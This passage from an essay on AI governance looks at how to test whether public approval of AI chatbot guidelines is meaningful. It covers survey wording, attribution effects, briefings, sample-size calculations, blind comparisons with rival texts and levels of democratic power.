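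The form of the question also matters. Bell and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with each principle, and Stray and colleagues asked about agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Fish and colleagues instead asked how well a statement captured a person's view. According to the literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, scales that name the quality in question generally measure it better than agree–disagree scales.

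Agreement bias cannot explain why some clauses did so much better than others with the same voters, because anyone who says yes to everything raises support for every clause. It could more plausibly explain part of the support that all the clauses shared. To measure that part, organisers could show half of the voters the rule against diagnosis and the other half a rule that permits it. If 63% supported the first and 50% the second, at least 13% of people would support whichever of the two contradictory rules they were shown.

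### Wording too bland to oppose

A person can read a guideline carefully and sincerely approve of it without committing to much. Few people would vote against high standards or respect for users, even if they disagreed about what an assistant should do in a difficult case.

Organisers could test how firm the support is by mentioning a drawback. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. For the clause that an assistant should always suggest consulting a medical professional, half of the voters could read a version that adds "even if the user has said that they cannot afford to see one". If support stayed near 94%, people would evidently want the rule despite that drawback. If it fell to 60%, much of the original support must have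 come from people who were not thinking of such users.

Mentioning a drawback can also make people more likely to say no, just as a pleasant phrase makes them more likely to say yes. A fair test would therefore use several versions of the question, including one that mentions a benefit, such as catching a serious illness early.

Anthis and colleagues ran into the problem of blandness while developing a method in which AI agents deliberate for people. They first had agents representing simulated people write rules for swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed so readily that the discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, and only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem.

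The simulated people then rated from 1 to 5 how well the policies represented their views. They gave their own group's policy 4.65 on average and another group's policy 3.97. In 69% of cases, they found the rule they most wanted in the other group's policy. Real people may be harder to please, but the result shows how a text can score well with outsiders by including content common to nearly all such texts.

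The team switched to having the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which forced them to disagree because more money for one priority meant less for another. A survey on guidelines could impose a similar limit by asking people to divide 100 points among, for example, caution, privacy, completeness and speed. It would reveal less about exact wording but more about what people would give up.

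Organisers can also judge a text's substance separately from its popularity. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) suggest asking whether a decision can be put into practice directly and whether it addresses the issue's real complexity. To test guidelines, two teams of developers could independently apply them to the same 50 prompts. If the teams often disagreed about what the guidelines required, a high approval rate would be weak evidence of which answers people wanted.

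### Knowing who wrote the text

The final voters in 2023 had heard how each policy was developed, and some may have supported it because members of the public and experts had worked on it.

Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021), in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, tested how far people follow the verdict of other citizens. They told people about a conference where a representative group had studied several policies for three days, and reported how support had changed there, without giving any new facts about the policies. One proposal was for government-funded savings accounts for children. It had the support of 64% of people who knew nothing of the conference, but only 40% of those who had learned that support there fell from 43% to 13%.

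The effect did not appear on every issue. Hearing the conference's verdict on immigration made no clear difference. The foreign aid policy was the only one of the four that had gained support at the conference. Among people who heard that verdict, 50% were in favour of the policy, compared with 42% of those who did not hear it. With fewer than 90 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a negative verdict from other citizens can lower support, but only weak evidence that a positive one can raise it.

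Telling people that citizens were involved in a decision can also affect how they see it. In *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, Germann ran a survey experiment with 1,308 people and found that a process can seem substantially more legitimate when it involves a mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen at random. Graham (2026) compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice across 42 policy issues in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both*. Assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate than taking no advice, but experts and written consultations had larger effects. Polling was the only source that made decisions seem less legitimate, so a company that advertises an approval check, which is a kind of poll, may gain little from it.

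However, *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics* reports surveys in three US states in which respondents were on average unsure about such groups or leaned towards distrusting them. Details of how the groups worked did not make them seem more legitimate. Explaining the process in 2023 could therefore have lowered support among some voters while raising it among others.

In *Deliberation Beyond the Room*, Heimann and Veri designed a Swiss survey that attributes recommendations to either a citizens' panel or parliament and varies the size of the majority behind them. A similar survey on AI guidelines could attribute the same text to the public, the company, or nobody, with 1,000 people in each group. If support were 75% when the text was attributed to the public and 66% when it was attributed to nobody, the attribution would account for nine percentage points.

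Someone with little time may reasonably follow the label, relying on people like themselves who have studied the issue. But their vote then measures trust in those people as well as approval of the text, and organisers can separate the two only if some respondents see no label.

### Information shown beforehand

The organisers chose what to put in the briefing that voters received in 2023, which could have influenced the votes. A briefing that explains the dangers of wrong diagnoses at length, but mentions in only one line that many people cannot see a doctor, would probably raise support for restrictions.

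The argument for informing participants before they vote is that the vote should measure considered opinion. Few people have a view on how an assistant should rank medical sources, and someone who meets the question for the first time may say yes out of habit or judge the policy by a single phrase. Views can change substantially in deliberative polls, in which a representative group studies and discusses an issue before answering. Sloman and colleagues cite *America in One Room*, a three-day meeting of about 500 US voters in 2019, where support for reducing the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the country fell from 37% to 22%. On this argument, 22% is the better guide to what Americans would think if they all had time to study the subject.

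Information can also help people who did not take part in the discussion. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) describe earlier evidence that voters learn more about a policy when they receive a mini-public's analysis of it. They also note the criticism that some social groups may benefit more than others. If a briefing on AI mainly helped people who already know the technology, their votes would be more considered than other people's.

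Even if the briefing is fair, the voters have read arguments about the chatbot's rules, and most of its users will have read none. A company that expects those users to react as the voters did may be wrong.

The organisers could measure opinion with and without the briefing by giving it to a random half of the sample. Suppose that in the half without the briefing, 55% supported a policy, 15% opposed it and 30% were unsure, while in the half with it, 75% supported the policy, 20% opposed it and 5% were unsure. The briefing would then have helped undecided people take a side, and they would have split in about the same proportions as people who already had a view. If opposition had instead fallen from 15% to 5%, the organisers would have reason to ask opponents whether the briefing had presented their case properly.

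Question order needs a similar test. In a 2008 experiment, Pew asked whether Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama. Of people who had first answered a similar question about Democratic leaders, 81% said yes, compared with 66% of those who had not. Earlier answers might likewise explain part of the rise in support after voters rated the clauses in 2023.

### Nothing to compare the text with

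A vote for or against one policy doesn't specify what happens if the policy loses. Voters may imagine a chatbot with no rules, or one with rules the company writes itself, and could support a mediocre policy because they expect something worse.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures approval of the same text more precisely. The abortion trial did compare the process's slate, which scored 84%, with a single-prompt slate, which scored 78%.

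To find out whether a six-point advantage is real, organisers need far more than the 100 people in that trial. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, called the significance level, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called the power. If separate groups rate the two texts, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.78 × 0.22) / (0.84 − 0.78)² ≈ 670

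where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. That makes about 1,340 people in total. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many.

The survey can be much smaller if the same people rate both texts, because only those who approve of exactly one text affect the gap. If 11% approved only of the first and 5% only of the second, about 350 people would be enough. If people's answers to the two texts were unrelated, the survey would need about 670, still half the total needed if separate groups rated each text.

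Fish and colleagues had the same 100 people rate both slates. With an 11% to 5% split, a survey of that size would detect a real six-point advantage only about a third of the time.

### A blind comparison of guidelines

The 2023 policies never faced a rival text. A suitable test for the medical policy would compare it with two others:

- the parts of OpenAI's Model Spec that deal with health questions
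- guidelines that a language model writes from the topic alone, without any contributions from the public

An editor would give the three texts the same length and format and remove anything that revealed their origin. Respondents would read them in random order, say whether they supported each one, and then choose among them. They would also explain their choices, since a preference for clearer prose would not be evidence about the public's part in writing the rules.

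About 780 people would be enough to detect a 55% to 45% preference between two of the texts. Three texts make three pairs to test, and each test adds another chance of a false result, so keeping the overall risk at 5% would require about 1,050 people.

If the public's policy clearly beat both rivals, the organisers would have much better evidence for their process than 75% support. But doctors had also improved the text, and that might be why it won. Adding a version that only doctors wrote would help separate their contribution from the public's.

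A tie with the plain model would be harder to interpret, since the model may have learned from its training data what people want. It would show that the organisers could have written an equally popular policy without a public process, at least on this subject. They might still want to involve the public for other reasons, such as giving people some control over the rules.

### Liking the process and liking its product

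In the main study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people took part in three processes for dividing a budget for AI safety. In the first, direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people, while another agent wrote the budget. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for their views in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and set the budget alone.

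On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI system, so representation by an agent closed a little over half of the gap between the single system and direct discussion. On a longer questionnaire, it closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

The wording of the 1-to-10 questions may have widened the gaps. One question reminded participants that they had worked directly on a policy "based on your views". The question about the single system described it as reasoning "without any additional input", although it too had interviewed the participants. The single system also came last on the questionnaires participants completed straight after each process, so the wording cannot fully explain the gaps.

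These ratings mostly concern the experience of taking part. The questionnaire asked separately whether people were satisfied with the budget itself, but the team reports a combined satisfaction score. Someone may enjoy the discussion and dislike the budget, or the reverse. One participant wrote that their agent was "steamrolled", a complaint about the process that could be true whatever the final budget was.

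The simulations that led up to this study included a more direct measure of the product. For each simulated person, the team compared the budget that person wanted with the budget the group produced:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. An even split can therefore come close to what many people want even if no one was consulted.

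In one set of 6,000 simulated discussions, the average similarity was 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for groups in which the person had no representative, so taking part accounted for only about six points of the 75.0. The same comparison with real participants would show how far each process moved the budget towards what they wanted, whether or not they enjoyed the process. The comparison should use the preferences they stated beforehand, since people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points during direct discussion.

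### Approval without power

The public might have no say even if all of the tests so far came out well. A landlord could write house rules that 90% of the tenants like without giving them any power to write, change or reject those rules. The Swiss AI Charter is a similar case. Its developers wrote it themselves, yet its articles won more support on average than any of the 2023 policies, which were developed with public input.

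Ovadya and colleagues, who include Andrew Konya, offer a scale for this difference. Their Democracy Levels describe how much power an organisation has handed over on a given subject:

- **Level 0:** The organisation decides alone.
- **Level 1:** A democratic process informs the organisation, which interprets the results as it likes.
- **Level 2:** The process produces a finished decision. The organisation carries it out unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance.
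- **Level 3:** The decision is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- **Level 4:** The organisation commits itself to starting a binding process whenever a certain condition is met.
- **Level 5:** A system of democratic checks and balances also decides when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's work on a public constitution at roughly level 1 and note that one of the constitution's clauses was used to train a released model. The 2023 policies were finished rules, as level 2 requires, but OpenAI had said in advance that the results would not bind it, so the policies also belong at level 1. An approval rate does not affect the level. The medical policy would have had the same 75% support whether OpenAI had promised to adopt it or had never read it.

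In their poster *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao take the criticism further. They mainly criticize projects that invite the public to rate chatbot answers and call this democratic. Companies ask for feedback in a form that suits their development work, and the people who give it have little control over how it is used. The ratings also leave out deliberation and dissent. According to sarin and Bao, including more people on these terms can even weaken opposition by making the company's decisions look legitimate.

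Only part of this criticism applies to collective dialogues, since participants write their own answers and criticise drafts. People in a fresh sample can only vote, and a company can cite their approval in its publicity. Organisers could give them more influence by publishing their objections and agreeing beforehand to revise the text if support falls below a certain level.

A defender of approval checks could reply that they have a more modest purpose, to detect when a small process has gone wrong. If 1,000 outsiders had rejected the medical policy, that would have been a good reason to doubt the process behind it. Their approval is therefore some evidence that the process did not go badly wrong, even though it gave them no power.

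How much evidence it provides depends on how easily a poor text could have passed. Suppose that before the vote there is an even chance that a text represents the public well. Suppose also that a good text would reach 75% support 95% of the time, and that a bland but unrepresentative one would do so 80% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the text is good only from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

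Suppose a survey stated each text's drawbacks and compared the text blind against a baseline, and only 30% of poor texts passed. A pass would then raise the probability that a text is good to 76%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a stricter test can provide much better evidence with the same number of voters.

It is also unclear how much power the public wants such groups to have. *Catching the deliberative wave* (2022) reports an experiment with a representative sample of Germans who had not taken part in citizen forums. They preferred advisory forums to forums with strong powers of their own. In Germany, though, an elected parliament makes the final decision, and voters can replace it. When a forum only advises an AI company, unelected executives make the final decision.

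A promise of power also carries risks. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a poor decision if the process behind it is weak. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) warn in *Scaling Up* that trust may suffer when authorities do not follow a mini-public's recommendations. A company could reduce both risks by adopting only recommendations that pass a demanding approval check and stating in advance the grounds on which it might still refuse.

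### The people who vote no

Even a binding vote with 80% support leaves a fifth of voters with a rule they did not support. In the United States, a fifth of adults is more than 50 million people. Some of them may be mildly unsure, while others may be the people the rule affects most.

A rule that limits what a chatbot may say about treatment could have 80% support and still do more harm than good. Suppose 80 out of 100 people each gain a little safety, counted as 1. The other 20 have no doctor and each lose a source of help, counted as −6. The total is 80 − 120 = −40. Bridging support could easily fail to reveal this harm, so the survey would have to ask how strongly people felt and whether the rule would affect them personally.

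Opponents may also differ in whether they accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) interviewed participants in AI-assisted group decisions and found that their willingness to accept an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with the decision than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. But some people trusted the process only when they won, including one who said, "when it fails, I question legitimacy".

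Graham's larger experiment is less encouraging. Outside advice made decisions seem more legitimate, especially to people who disliked the policy, but it did not make those people more willing to accept the outcome. People can apparently think a decision was properly made and still refuse to accept it. An approval check could ask everyone who votes no whether the process was fair and whether they could live with the rule. The answers would distinguish between two policies with 80% support, one that half of its opponents could live with and one that nearly all of its opponents find intolerable.
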